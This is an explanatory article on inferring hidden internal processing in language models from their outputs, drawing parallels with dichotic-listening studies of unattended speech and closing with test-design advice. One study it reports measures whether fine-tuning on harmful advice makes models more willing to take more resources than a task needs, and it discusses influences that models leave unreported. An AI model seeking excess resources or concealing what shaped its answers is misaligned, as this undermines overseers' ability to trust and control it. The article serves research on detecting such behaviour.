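# Inferring Hidden Computation in Language Models from Their Outputs

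## What an outside observer can see, and what is to be inferred

A language model is a program that continues text. To do this, it carries out a very long series of numerical operations, its internal computation, and its output shows little of them. Researchers with internal access, meaning the ability to read or change the numbers inside the model, can examine the rest directly. Most users, journalists and outside auditors can see only inputs and outputs. They have to infer whether a model processed something that doesn't appear in its output, much as psychologists once had to infer what listeners took in from speech they were trying to ignore.

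Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a small example. The company's model, Claude, receives the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and answers "8". The question has two steps, identifying the animal and then counting its legs, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. An observer who sees only these two texts wants to know what happened in between.

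The model may have identified a spider and then recalled how many legs spiders have, or it may have learned to go straight from web-spinning to eight legs, since the two appear together in a great deal of text. Researchers call the second route a shortcut, meaning a way to reach the right answer without the intermediate step. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may have appeared together so often in the training text that the model can answer without working out the year, or it may guess a common host.

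In the spider example, Anthropic's researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from "8" to "6". This showed that the second step took its input from the first. An observer without internal access cannot run this test and has to rely on the outputs and general knowledge of how such models work.

### From prompt to answer

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives each one a position in the sequence. At every position it keeps a long list of numbers called a vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that this vector at first encodes little more than which token is at that position. A stack of layers then updates the vector in sequence. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every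 token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The program writes a longer reply by repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the text and running the layers again.

Layers of the standard design, the transformer, have two parts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe them as attention, which moves information between positions, and a "multi-layer perceptron", which processes information within each position. The traffic between positions runs in one direction only. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, write the rule in a form equivalent to this:

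r(i, k) = h_k( r(1, k−1), r(2, k−1), …, r(i, k−1) )

Here r(i, k) is the vector at position i after layer k, and h_k is the operation that layer k performs. No vector on the right-hand side comes from a position later than i or from layer k or above.

An outside observer can infer that the vector at "legs" contains no information about webs, because "spins webs" comes later in the sentence. If the model identifies the animal from its webs, it does so at "spins" or afterwards. Depth also limits what the model can do. If the model first represents the spider at "webs" in layer 20, the final position, "is", can read it only from layer 21 onwards. If the model recalls leg counts only in earlier layers, it cannot use the spider in that step. This seems to be a real cause of failure. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites work by Biran and colleagues, who corrected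 up to 66% of previously wrong answers to two-step questions by copying vectors from late layers back into earlier ones.

As a language model generates text, it stores the numbers that attention needs from each position in a key-value cache and uses them at later positions instead of recomputing them. A reader sees only the token at each position, not these stored numbers.

Brauer and colleagues measured how much information a model can build up at tokens that mean nothing. They gave DeepSeek V3, a large model with publicly available weights, questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, each followed by 100 dots and a slot for the answer. They used 500 pairs of questions that shared the number to add but differed in the fact to recall. The visible dots were identical in both questions, and the researchers copied the model's stored states at the dots alone from the first question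 to the second. The first question's answer then rose from about rank 96 to about rank 11 among the second question's candidate tokens. In 13% of cases, the model gave the first question's answer outright.

### No reaction time

People take longer to answer hard questions, and psychologists have long used the delay as a measure of mental work. Language models offer no direct counterpart, because they use a fixed amount of processing for each token. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) contrasts them with human speakers on this point. Easy and hard tokens pass through the same number of layers. DeepSeek V3, for instance, activates about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for every token. A user's wait mostly reflects the length of the text and the load on the servers.

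The number of tokens a model writes before it answers is the nearest substitute for a direct measure of how much it computes. A model that writes out its reasoning before the answer, called a chain of thought, can write more when a problem is harder. Some experimental designs also vary the amount of processing per token. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) mentions models trained to predict when a token needs further computation.

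Fixed depth also limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass. Pfau and colleagues summarise theoretical results showing that, without intermediate tokens, a transformer cannot solve certain problems in general, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected. A sufficiently long chain of thought removes this limit. These results concern what happens as the input grows, so they don't rule out a correct immediate answer to any particular short puzzle. A two-step question about spiders is well within the limit.

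### What the observer has to work with

An outside observer can see at least the text of a reply. Each reply is one draw from the model's probabilities, so an observer who sends the same prompt many times can estimate those probabilities from how often each reply appears. Some services also return token probabilities directly, at least for the most likely tokens. These are most useful when effects are small. If a change to the prompt lowers the probability of the correct answer, "8", from 99% to 95%, twenty replies to each version would contain, on average, 0.2 wrong answers before the change and one after it, a difference too small to rely on. With token probabilities, the observer can see the shift after one request per version.

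Many services also report the number of reasoning tokens, even when they withhold the reasoning. This number shows how much the model wrote before its answer, but not what it wrote. Text, samples, probabilities and counts are all behavioural evidence, which is the only kind an outside observer has.

An observer of a commercial service usually isn't dealing with a bare model. The company may put its own instructions ahead of the user's text, let the model call a search engine or run code, or have the model write a chain of thought and then not show it. The observer can mistake any of these for hidden internal computation, when the work took place in text that the observer never received.

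In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt tested whether models could answer multi-step questions immediately, with no written reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt supplied the opening of its reply through OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests to many companies' models, and marked any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions right in its best condition. Greenblatt notes a small chance that this figure is much too high, because the model may sometimes have reasoned without OpenRouter returning the reasoning.

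Running an open-weights model on the researcher's own machine removes that doubt, since no other party can add or withhold text. Behavioural evidence from a closed service is always about the whole service, so drawing conclusions about the model itself requires a further assumption about what the company does between the user and the model.

### Three meanings of "unused"

People who suspect hidden processing often describe it as processing that the model "doesn't use". That phrase covers three situations, and the web-spinning prompt can illustrate all of them.

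The spider is an unreported influence, because the model uses it to get to "8" but doesn't write it down. Of the three situations, this one gives an outside observer the best chance of inferring the hidden step, because the intermediate result affects this output.

Now suppose that, while processing the same prompt, the model also computes that spiders make their webs of silk. The answer "8" doesn't depend on this, but if the user then asked what webs are made of, the result might already be in the model's stored states.

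There is good evidence that models hold results in a form that several tasks can use. In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude four prompts asking for France's capital, language, continent and currency, and made the same internal edit in each, replacing "France" with "China". The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

Wu and colleagues built an artificial task to test whether a model trained to predict the next token would compute anything useful only for later tokens. A small transformer reads a sequence of random numbers. At most positions the correct output is the current number, but with probability p it is a sum of sine values, one for each of the ten preceding numbers. The sine of the current number is therefore useful only if one of the next ten positions requires the sum. With p at 0.01, there is about a 90% chance that none of them does (0.99 to the tenth power). The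 models still learned to compute the sine in advance. Their error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for models whose training removed any reward for preparing for later positions, and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

The evidence for natural language is more mixed. In small models such as GPT-2, Wu and colleagues found little sign of features computed specifically to prepare for later tokens. The features that help with the next token mostly help later as well. Preparation became more important in larger models, though the largest they mention has 2.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Rofin and colleagues give another explanation for such features. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it is useful at one position will also appear at positions where it isn't. On that account, a model might represent silk in the legs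 question merely because silk matters in other sentences about webs.

Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor could do without it. A particular model may still rely on such a feature, so "useless" here doesn't mean "without effect".

The remaining situation is inert computation. For example, a component might count the letters in "webs" and write the result, four, into a part of the vector that no later operation reads, on this prompt or any other. Removing the component would leave every output on every input unchanged, so no behavioural test could detect it.

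An observer can't distinguish the silk from the letter count using the legs question alone, because neither affects the answer. Distinguishing them requires a second task in which silk would matter. If silk has no visible effect on that task, it might still have one on a third.

### From a changed input to a changed output

Nearly every test of a model from the outside rests on one inference. Let x be the part of the input under study, c everything else that the model receives, and P(y | x, c) the probability of output y. Replace x with x′ and keep c as it was. If

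P(y | x, c) ≠ P(y | x′, c) for some output y,

then information that separates x from x′ reached the output.

A model's next-token probabilities depend only on its final vector at the last position. Since x and x′ led to different probabilities, they must have led to different final vectors. Because x was the only thing that changed, the difference began there and reached the final vector along at least one path through the layers.

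In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When "Oakland" replaces "Dallas", the answer becomes "Sacramento". The two answers show only that some information distinguishing Dallas from Oakland affected the output. They don't establish that the model ever represented Texas, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would also produce the first answer.

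The conclusion follows only if everything else stayed the same. If the company updated the model between the two requests, or its hidden instructions include the time of day, or a search returned different pages, then c changed as well. Two replies can also differ even when the probabilities are the same, because the program picks tokens partly at random.

An observer can infer that a model used part of the prompt if changing that part changes the output, but can't infer that the model ignored it if the output stays the same. When Houston replaces Dallas, the correct answer is still Austin because both cities are in Texas, so a model that used the city could give the same answer. Even identical probabilities would show only that the difference between these two cities had no effect on this particular output.

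A changed output also doesn't show where the processing took place. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found that a genuine two-step route through Texas and a shortcut both contributed to the answer "Austin." They caution that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The location can also depend on the prompt's format. When Brauer and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 solve small systems of equations with nothing between the problem and the answer, the intermediate values formed at the answer position, in a single pass. When 25 dots came before the answer, the same values were spread across the dots.

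When a model found its answer is just as hard to infer. A model that solves A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 and writes out its steps might have the answer before it writes a word or find it along the way, and the written steps could be the same in both cases. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki et al., 2024) states that outputs alone cannot distinguish the two. Kudo and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that try to read a value off the model's internal vectors. On problems of this form, with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, the best probe recovered A only 18% of the time from the vectors before the written reasoning began, and 100% of the time from those after. In this setting, then, the model found the answer as it wrote, but establishing this required access to its internals.

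Even the order of steps within a single pass is uncertain. Biran and colleagues reported that models handle the first step of a two-step question in earlier layers and the second in later ones. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tests whether models follow that order.

An outside observer may also be unable to tell in what form a model holds information. Anthropic showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the set of internal patterns that the model draws on for its reports. Claude then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently held the language of the passage in more than one form and used different forms for different tasks. An outside observer who swapped the Spanish passage for a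 French one would expect all three answers to change together, and so could not tell the forms apart.

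## How attention research detected unattended processing

Psychologists made this kind of inference about people long before language models existed. To find out what happens to speech that a listener is trying to ignore, they changed that speech and checked whether the listener responded differently to other speech.

The usual set-up is dichotic listening, in which a listener wears headphones that play a different message into each ear and tries to follow only one. Cherry (1953), in *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech*, used it to study how people pick out one voice in a noisy room, which he called the "cocktail party problem". He treated his listeners as devices that turn signals into responses and gave little weight to their own impressions, much as an outside observer has to do with a model.

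Cherry first mixed two passages, read by the same speaker, on a single tape. Listeners could separate them almost completely, but only with great effort, replaying some phrases 10 to 20 times. This was hard partly because overlapping sounds mask each other, an effect that Bronkhorst (2015), in *The cocktail-party problem revisited*, locates in the ear and brainstem. When Cherry played one passage into each ear instead, listeners had no difficulty following either.

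He then had them repeat one passage aloud as it played, a task psychologists call shadowing. This lets the experimenter check continuously that the listener is attending to the correct ear. The listeners did it easily, speaking in a flat voice a moment behind the recording, though they often had little idea what the passage was about. When Cherry asked them afterwards about the other ear, they could say little except that it had carried sounds.

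Cherry varied the ignored message to find out what listeners had picked up from it. In one test it changed from English to German partway through. When asked about the language, one listener "did not know at all, but assumed it was English", and others gave similar answers. Listeners always noticed a steady tone, and nearly always noticed a change from a man's voice to a woman's. They recognised ordinary speech as speech, but none could identify any words. When Cherry played speech backwards, a few thought there was something odd about it and others took it for normal speech.

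These results measure only what listeners could report. Someone who understood a word and immediately forgot it would have given the same answers. Cherry also found that words from the ignored ear could register. He played the same passage into both ears, with a delay between the two copies, and slowly shortened the delay. At some point nearly all the listeners recognised that both ears carried the same words, although nobody had told them to expect it.

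### Theories of the filter

In 1958 the psychologist Donald Broadbent proposed that a filter selects one message by its physical features, such as pitch, loudness and location, and that people analyse only the selected message for meaning. A University of Stirling thesis by Richardson describes findings that conflicted with this theory. In 1959 Neville Moray reported that people repeating one message aloud reacted when their own name occurred in a second message played at the same time. Only about a third of listeners notice their name in such tests, but a filter based only on physical features should have blocked it every time.

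A year later Anne Treisman had people shadow a passage that switched ears mid-sentence. Fifteen of the 18 listeners followed it into the wrong ear for a word or two before going back, and only three reported having done so. Treisman concluded that the filter weakens the ignored message without blocking it. A word needs less signal to get through if it fits what the listener has just heard or is as important as the listener's name. In 1963 Deutsch and Deutsch went further and proposed that people analyse everything they hear for meaning and select only when they respond. As Richardson points out, the two theories differ mainly in the stage at which selection takes place, which made it hard to devise an experiment to decide between them.

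### An ambiguous sentence as a detector

In 1972 James Lackner and Merrill Garrett published an experiment that didn't require listeners to report anything about the ignored ear. They played an ambiguous sentence into the attended ear. Hofstadter and Dennett (1982) give the example "He put out the lantern to signal the attack." The man may have extinguished the lantern or placed it outside where someone would see it.

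At the same time, the other ear received a second sentence. For one group, this sentence favoured one of the two readings, as "He extinguished the lantern" does. A control group heard something neutral or irrelevant. Immediately afterwards, each listener paraphrased the attended sentence, which generally requires choosing a reading.

The listeners who had received the helpful sentence couldn't report it, but they chose the reading it favoured significantly more often than the control group did. Hoppe and Kess, in *Discourse Constraints in Ambiguity Processing*, add that Lackner and Garrett could push listeners towards either reading, including the less likely one. The effect held for sentences with ambiguous words and for those with ambiguous structures.

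Both groups attended to the same sentence, so the difference between them must have come from the sentence they ignored. The inference about Dallas and Oakland has the same form.

The evidence for this lies entirely in the difference between the groups. A single listener who says that the man extinguished the lantern may simply prefer that reading, as some of the control group did. The groups could differ only because the attended sentence had two readings. If it had been "He blew out the lantern", everyone would have paraphrased it in much the same way, however well they had understood the sentence in the other ear. The control group may have processed its irrelevant sentence just as thoroughly, but the paraphrases couldn't have revealed this because that sentence had no bearing on the lantern.

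The test's sensitivity also depends on how evenly balanced the two readings are. Suppose the ignored sentence triples the odds of the "extinguished" reading. If half the control group choose that reading anyway, the share rises to 75%, or from 10 to 15 listeners in a group of twenty. If 95% choose it anyway, the same tripling takes the odds from 19 to 1 up to 57 to 1, but the share rises only to about 98%, which is less than one extra listener in twenty.

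### When a story points the other way

In 1986 Hoppe and Kess tested whether the effect persists when listeners already have a reason to prefer one reading. Their 80 listeners heard 21 ambiguous sentences, each preceded by a story of 65 to 70 words that favored one of the sentence's two meanings. The ambiguous sentence played in the right ear. The left ear received a nearly identical sentence, slightly quieter and slightly later, with a few words changed so that only one meaning was possible. For some listeners the story and the ignored left-ear sentence supported the same meaning, and for others they conflicted.

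For each sentence, Hoppe and Kess compared how often listeners gave each meaning. This produced 42 comparisons in which the story and the ignored sentence agreed and 42 in which they conflicted.

| Story and ignored sentence | Story's meaning significantly more common | No significant difference | Other meaning significantly more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 36 | 5 | 1 |
| Conflicted | 28 | 13 | 1 |

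When the story and the ignored sentence conflicted, the story had the stronger influence in 28 comparisons and the ignored sentence in one. Hoppe and Kess concluded that people who hear an ambiguous sentence in a natural context process only the meaning that fits. They thought Lackner and Garrett had found an influence from the ignored ear because that study presented its sentences without context.

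The figures clearly show that a story outweighs an ignored sentence, but they are much weaker evidence that the ignored sentence had no effect. Testing that would require comparing listeners who heard the same story but different ignored sentences, and Hoppe and Kess don't report this comparison directly. Their totals suggest some influence, since paraphrases matched the story's meaning 36 times when the ignored sentence supported it and only 28 times when it didn't. They suggest this only weakly, because the same listeners contributed to many of the comparisons and about a quarter of all responses fitted neither meaning, mostly because people repeated the sentence instead of paraphrasing it. Also, when a strong story leads nearly all listeners to the same meaning, even a large change in the odds barely alters the count.

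Other researchers questioned how much ignored speech people can take in. In 1973 Donald MacKay had people shadow ambiguous sentences, such as one about throwing stones at a bank, while a single word, "river" or "money", played in the other ear. They later tended to interpret the sentence to match the word. In 1979 Newstead and Dennis found that this effect disappeared when the word was part of a sentence in the ignored ear. A lone word after silence may draw the listener's attention, in which case MacKay's result is weak evidence about speech that people succeed in ignoring.

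### Measures that don't rely on paraphrase

Faster responses can also reveal that people processed speech they were ignoring. People recognise "nurse" more quickly after "doctor" than after an unrelated word, an effect called semantic priming. In 2015, Aydelott and colleagues tested whether a related word in the ignored ear would speed up responses to a word in the attended ear. It did when the speech was equally loud in both ears, but not when the ignored speech was 12 decibels quieter. Testing only the quieter speech would therefore have missed the effect.

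Some researchers measured a bodily response instead. In 1972 Corteen and Wood paired some city names with mild electric shocks. They later played city names into people's ignored ear while they shadowed a passage in the other, and measured their skin conductance, which changes with slight sweating. Both the names paired with shocks and the names of other cities produced a response, which suggests that listeners had processed some of the words' meaning. This method is useful because it needs no answer from the listener. But Wardlaw and Kroll failed to reproduce the result in 1976, so the finding is weak evidence on its own.

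An experiment can also measure the effect later, in a different task. In 1984 Eich had people shadow one message while the other ear received word pairs such as "taxi" and "fare". When he later read out words for them to spell, they were more likely to write "fare" instead of the more common "fair", although they did not recognise the words as ones they had heard. Wood and colleagues repeated this in 1997 and found the same effect when the attended speech ran at 85 words a minute, but not at 170. This suggests that Eich's listeners had time to switch to the other ear now and then. But people in the faster condition did remember words from the ignored ear, which counts against that explanation.

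In *The Fate of the Unattended Revisited*, Richardson, McCulloch and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce such switching by making the main task visual. Participants memorised sequences on a screen while speech they were supposed to ignore played in the background. In some conditions, the speech contained words related to the less common meaning of a homophone, such as "fare" (which sounds like "fair"), with or without the homophone itself. In other conditions, participants heard the same words backwards or heard nothing. In a later spelling task, they were more likely to use the less common spelling after meaningful speech, even when they had heard only the related words. Most reported no awareness of this.

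The meaning of the speech did not materially disrupt the memory task. Many earlier experiments had found the same thing, and some psychologists had taken this as evidence that people filter out the meaning of background speech. Richardson and colleagues argue instead that remembering a string of digits makes little use of meaning, so the meaning of background speech does not interfere with it. They cite a study in which meaningful speech disrupted Chinese readers when they had to judge whether sentences made sense, but not when they only had to spot false characters. Processing that has no measurable effect on one task may therefore affect another.

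None of these measures shows by itself which property of the ignored material had the effect. In *Both attended and unattended contexts influence speech perception to the same degree*, Bosker (2019) found that the speed of the preceding speech changed how Dutch listeners heard an ambiguous speech sound, whether or not they were attending to that speech. This effect depends on timing and doesn't require understanding the words. Lackner and Garrett's result is harder to explain by sound alone, because the paraphrases shifted towards the ignored sentence's meaning.

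### Did the listeners really ignore it?

All of this assumes that people attended only to the ear they were supposed to follow. In 2004, Lachter, Forster and Ruthruff reviewed the evidence against Broadbent's filter in *Forty-five years after broadbent (1958)* and found strong reasons to doubt that evidence. They objected that a person's attention can shift briefly to the supposedly ignored material and return without the person noticing. In the lantern experiment, a shift long enough to catch the word "extinguished" could produce the whole effect. The listener might forget the word a moment later and honestly report not hearing it.

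Treisman's experiment shows that slips of this kind happen, since most of her listeners spoke words from the wrong ear and few reported it. But the same result can also support the opposite view, because something about the words in the ignored ear must have led listeners to follow them.

Lachter and colleagues ran five experiments with much tighter control over attention, using written words instead of speech. People decided whether a string of letters was a real word. Cues directed their attention to that string, while another word appeared elsewhere on the screen for 55 milliseconds, too briefly for attention to move there, before a mask of symbols replaced it. Seeing the same word in the ignored position gave no detectable advantage. The effect was strong when people attended to these brief words, so the words were readable and the test could detect their influence.

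But similar precautions did not eliminate every effect. In a later set of experiments, 96 people named the colour of a bar while a word such as "cherry" or "lemon" appeared beside it for 50 milliseconds. They responded about 4 milliseconds more slowly when the word suggested the wrong colour than when it suggested the right one. Such a small effect may reflect occasional slips of attention, but it appeared for all eight words. Neither result settles what happened in Lackner and Garrett's experiment, where the sentences were spoken and lasted long enough for attention to move back and forth.

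### Criteria for unreported processing

Mitroff, Simons and Franconeri, in *The Siren Song of Implicit Change Detection*, set out in 2002 what an experiment must establish before anyone can claim that people perceived something without awareness. They credit these dissociation criteria to the psychologists Eyal Reingold and Philip Merikle:

- The measure of awareness must capture everything of which the person is aware. Reingold and Merikle call this the exhaustiveness assumption.
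- That measure must show no sensitivity at all to the material in question.
- Another measure must show that the material had an effect.

The exhaustiveness assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Mitroff and colleagues describe an experiment in which a researcher holding a basketball asked a passer-by for directions. A group then walked between the two, and someone in it took the ball. Most passers-by didn't mention any change when asked whether they had noticed one. But when asked more pointed questions, many remembered the basketball and could even describe it. An experimenter who had stopped at the first question would have concluded that they could not report any memory of the ball.

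Slow responses can be misleading too. In an earlier experiment, people said whether two pictures were the same. Most people took longer to answer "same" when they had missed a change than when there had been none, which looked like detection without awareness. Mitroff and colleagues suggest that people may have half-noticed the change and hesitated before answering "same" because they were unsure. A yes-or-no answer is an incomplete measure of awareness because it doesn't record that doubt.

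By these criteria, the lantern experiment provides good evidence of influence but much weaker evidence that listeners were unaware of the sentence at the time. They reported on the ignored ear only after the sentences had ended, when they might have forgotten what they heard. Hoppe and Kess didn't ask their listeners whether they had noticed a difference between the two sentences, yet 10% volunteered that they had, at least once. More would probably have said so if asked. Asking throughout the experiment has a drawback too, because, as Richardson and colleagues point out, people who expect questions about the ignored ear may start listening to it.

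Psychologists have disagreed about what to conclude when an experiment does not meet the criteria. According to *Unconscious processes*, Daniel Holender found little or no evidence of unconscious perception in a 1986 review of results that other reviewers considered overwhelming. Morton (1986), in *What Do You Mean by Conscious?*, replied that his theory of word recognition required people to analyse meaning without consciousness. He challenged Holender to prove otherwise and asked, "Whose is the burden of proof?" An experiment that fails the criteria excludes neither explanation, so it leaves this question open.

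### From listeners to language models

An observer can adapt the lantern test to a language model by asking it to paraphrase "He put out the lantern to signal the attack" in a prompt that also includes either "He extinguished the lantern" or a neutral sentence. The observer then compares how often each reading of "put out" appears under the two versions of the prompt. The parts of the two tests correspond as follows.

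| With a listener | With a language model | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Message in the attended ear | The text that the question is about | All the text arrives in one sequence, and the same layers process it |
| Message in the ignored ear | Other text in the prompt | The model still has access to it while writing the answer |
| Ambiguous sentence | A question with two defensible answers | Little difference, provided neither answer is nearly certain |
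| Helpful or neutral sentence in the ignored ear | Text that favours one answer, or neutral text | The model may reasonably take the extra text as relevant context |
| Paraphrase | The answer, over many samples | The observer can repeat the same prompt exactly, while a listener remembers earlier trials |
| Skin conductance | Token probabilities, where the service offers them | The probabilities produce the answer itself, so they aren't a separate response |
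| Questions about the ignored ear | Whether the answer mentions the extra text, or a follow-up question about it | A follow-up question lets the model read the text again |
| Attention slip | No direct counterpart | The model has no single focus that could move away and return |

The word "attention" is the most misleading part of the comparison. In a transformer it names a calculation that every layer performs. When the model processes position i, each of several parallel units, called attention heads, assigns a weight to every position j up to and including i:

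w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, i))]

Here s(i, j) is a score that the head computes from the vectors at the two positions. The head then adds up information from all these positions in proportion to their weights. An exponential is always greater than zero, so in the standard design every earlier token receives some weight, though it may be tiny. Some models restrict certain layers to nearby text. Different heads can weight the same sentence very differently at the same moment. A head that gives the sentence almost no weight may still pick up its content from a later position, if another head has already copied it there.

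This calculation has no equivalent of making a listener ignore one ear. Researchers did not know whether people processed the meaning of ignored speech at all, and a shift in the paraphrases was evidence that they did. With a model, the observer already knows that the extra sentence went through the layers. A shift in the answers shows that the sentence affected the result. If the neutral sentence was similar in wording and length, the shift may also suggest that the extra sentence's meaning affected the result. Shadowing has no ready equivalent either. It keeps listeners busy because people can do only so much at once, and a model may not have the same limits.

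Reports from listeners and models also differ. A listener who missed the sentence about the lantern can't go back and hear it again, but the sentence remains in the model's prompt. If the observer asks whether the prompt mentioned a lantern being extinguished, the model can answer yes whether or not the sentence influenced its earlier paraphrase. The paraphrase isn't a complete measure of report either, because nobody asked the model to list its influences. The observer can establish that an influence went unreported without taking a view on whether a model is aware of anything.

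"Ignored" can also mean different things for a model. If the extra sentence is merely irrelevant to the question, its influence on the answer may be reasonable, since a person who finds two sentences about a lantern on the same page would also assume that they belong together. If the prompt tells the model to disregard the sentence, a shift towards "extinguished" shows that the instruction didn't fully work. If the answer just doesn't mention the sentence, the reason may simply be brevity, since writers rarely explain how they chose a paraphrase. Experiments on unmentioned cues in prompts therefore usually ask the model to explain its answer, which gives it an opportunity to mention the cue.

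## Designing a test: comparisons, measures and sample size

Comparing a model's outputs under two versions of a prompt can reveal a hidden process only if that process and its rivals, meaning the other explanations for the same output, predict different results. The procedure runs as follows:

1. State the hidden process and its rivals.
2. Find an output on which they predict different results.
3. Write matched prompts that differ in one respect.
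4. Fix the scoring and the main comparison before seeing any answers.
5. Run all the versions under the same conditions.
6. Repeat the test with reworded prompts.

People who have recently read an ambiguous word in one sense tend to think of that sense when they see the word again. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested whether ChatGPT and Vicuna, a smaller open model, do the same. The models received 44 sentences, some containing ambiguous words, such as "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm". They then had to give a word associated with "post", and an answer such as "work", unlike "mail", would fit the job sense.

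A model may answer "work" for at least two reasons. It may have carried over the sense in which the sentence used "post", or the sentence may simply have made work a likely topic. To distinguish between these explanations, Cai and colleagues included sentences such as "The man accepted the job in the accountancy firm", which keep the topic but drop the ambiguous word. They also included a condition with no related sentence.

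ChatGPT's answers fitted the relevant sense 53% of the time after the ambiguous word, 38% after the synonym and 33% with no related sentence. For Vicuna, the figures were 32%, 19% and 15%. Topic alone can't explain the increase, because the ambiguous word had a clearly larger effect than its synonym in both models. Topic may still explain a little of it, since ChatGPT's five-point difference between the synonym and no related sentence narrowly missed statistical significance. Without the synonym condition, the researchers would have seen a 20-point effect in ChatGPT and been unable to tell whether it came from the word itself or only from its topic.

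Cai and colleagues also registered their plans before running the experiments. Registering plans matters most when answers are hard to classify, as many of the paraphrases in Hoppe and Kess's study were. An experimenter who decides how to count such answers after seeing the results can easily bias them. The scoring rules should cover refusals and unusable answers. The scorer shouldn't know which version of the prompt produced each answer.

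The scorer is often another language model. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) gave two small open models extra training on medical advice, some of it harmful. He then checked whether this had changed their answers to unrelated questions, such as whether they would take more resources than a task required. A third model sorted the answers into categories. When it scored 600 answers twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, but it also forced answers that showed a misunderstanding of the question into one of the categories. If a scorer makes the same mistakes in every condition, they largely cancel out in the comparison.

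Kaplan's design includes two checks that suit almost any behavioural test. The first compares each model with itself. Every model answered all the questions twice, and the two sets of answers on self-interest differed significantly in 2 of 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce. The second is a positive control, a condition in which the effect should appear. One model declined the extra resources 12 points less often after training on harmful advice only than after training on correct advice, so the test could detect a change of that size. To find out whether an unmentioned sentence affects an answer, an observer could include a positive control in which the prompt tells the model to rely on that sentence. If the answers still don't change, the test is too insensitive for a negative result to be informative.

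### Choosing a measure

The observer also has to choose what to measure. The main options differ in what they can detect and how many requests they require.

| Measure | What it detects | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Effects large enough to turn right answers into wrong ones, or the reverse | One request per item and version, but many items, all with known answers |
| Choice frequency over repeated samples | Shifts between answers, even when both are defensible | Many requests per item |
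| Log-probability of an answer | Small shifts, even when the most likely answer stays the same | One request per item and version, but few services offer it fully, and the model must answer without written reasoning |
| Number of reasoning tokens | Changes in how much the model writes before answering | Cheap to record, but varies between replies and has many possible causes |

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so it is zero for an answer the model is certain to give and more negative for less likely ones. Log-probabilities are usually the most efficient measure when a service provides them. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers a case where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions, from 0% to 100%. Using the probabilities instead of one sampled answer per question removes two-thirds of the variance in the average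 score. Repeated sampling removes a third of the variance with two samples per question, half with four and five-ninths with six. The third that remains even when using probabilities comes from the choice of questions, so only more questions can reduce it.

When a service returns log-probabilities only for the most likely tokens, the missing values can distort the results. In *Semantic Priming in GPT*, Colombi and Strapparava (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to fill in the blank in sentences such as "The Ferrari finished six places … the Mercedes". A related word ("below") or an unrelated one ("postage") came first, and they recorded the log-probability of the target, "above". They requested the 15 most likely alternatives at each step, but had no value for the target in 40% of trials. In the 127 pairs with both values, the related word had a significant effect. When they replaced the missing values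 with statistical estimates, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.088).

Neither analysis is fully satisfactory, because a target is more likely to be missing when its probability is low. If the unrelated word pushes the target off the list, dropping that pair discards a case in which the related word made a large difference. A safer design uses questions with two short answers that both reliably appear on the list.

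Some researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. This removes randomness from the answers, but it can also hide or exaggerate an effect. If an extra sentence raises the chance of one reading from 55% to 65%, the model will give that reading every time, with or without the sentence. If the sentence raises the chance from 49% to 51%, the answers will appear to reverse completely. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

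Reasoning-token counts are harder to interpret. A model may write more because the problem is harder, because the prompt contains conflicting information or because the prompt's wording invites a longer style. The counts are still useful as a check. Kaplan separately reported how often a model used up its 8,000-token allowance without answering, so that failures to finish weren't confused with changes in the answers.

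### Why ambiguous items are the most sensitive

As with the listeners' paraphrases, an influence of fixed strength changes a percentage most when the two answers start out evenly balanced. The log-odds of an answer with probability p make this precise:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

This scale suits language models well. When a model chooses between two single-token answers at the standard temperature, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities equals the difference between their scores in the final layer. An influence that adds 0.5 to one answer's score therefore adds 0.5 to its log-odds, whatever the starting point. The effect on the percentage varies a great deal:

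| Before | After a shift of 0.5 in log-odds | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 80% | 86.8% | 6.8 |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 |

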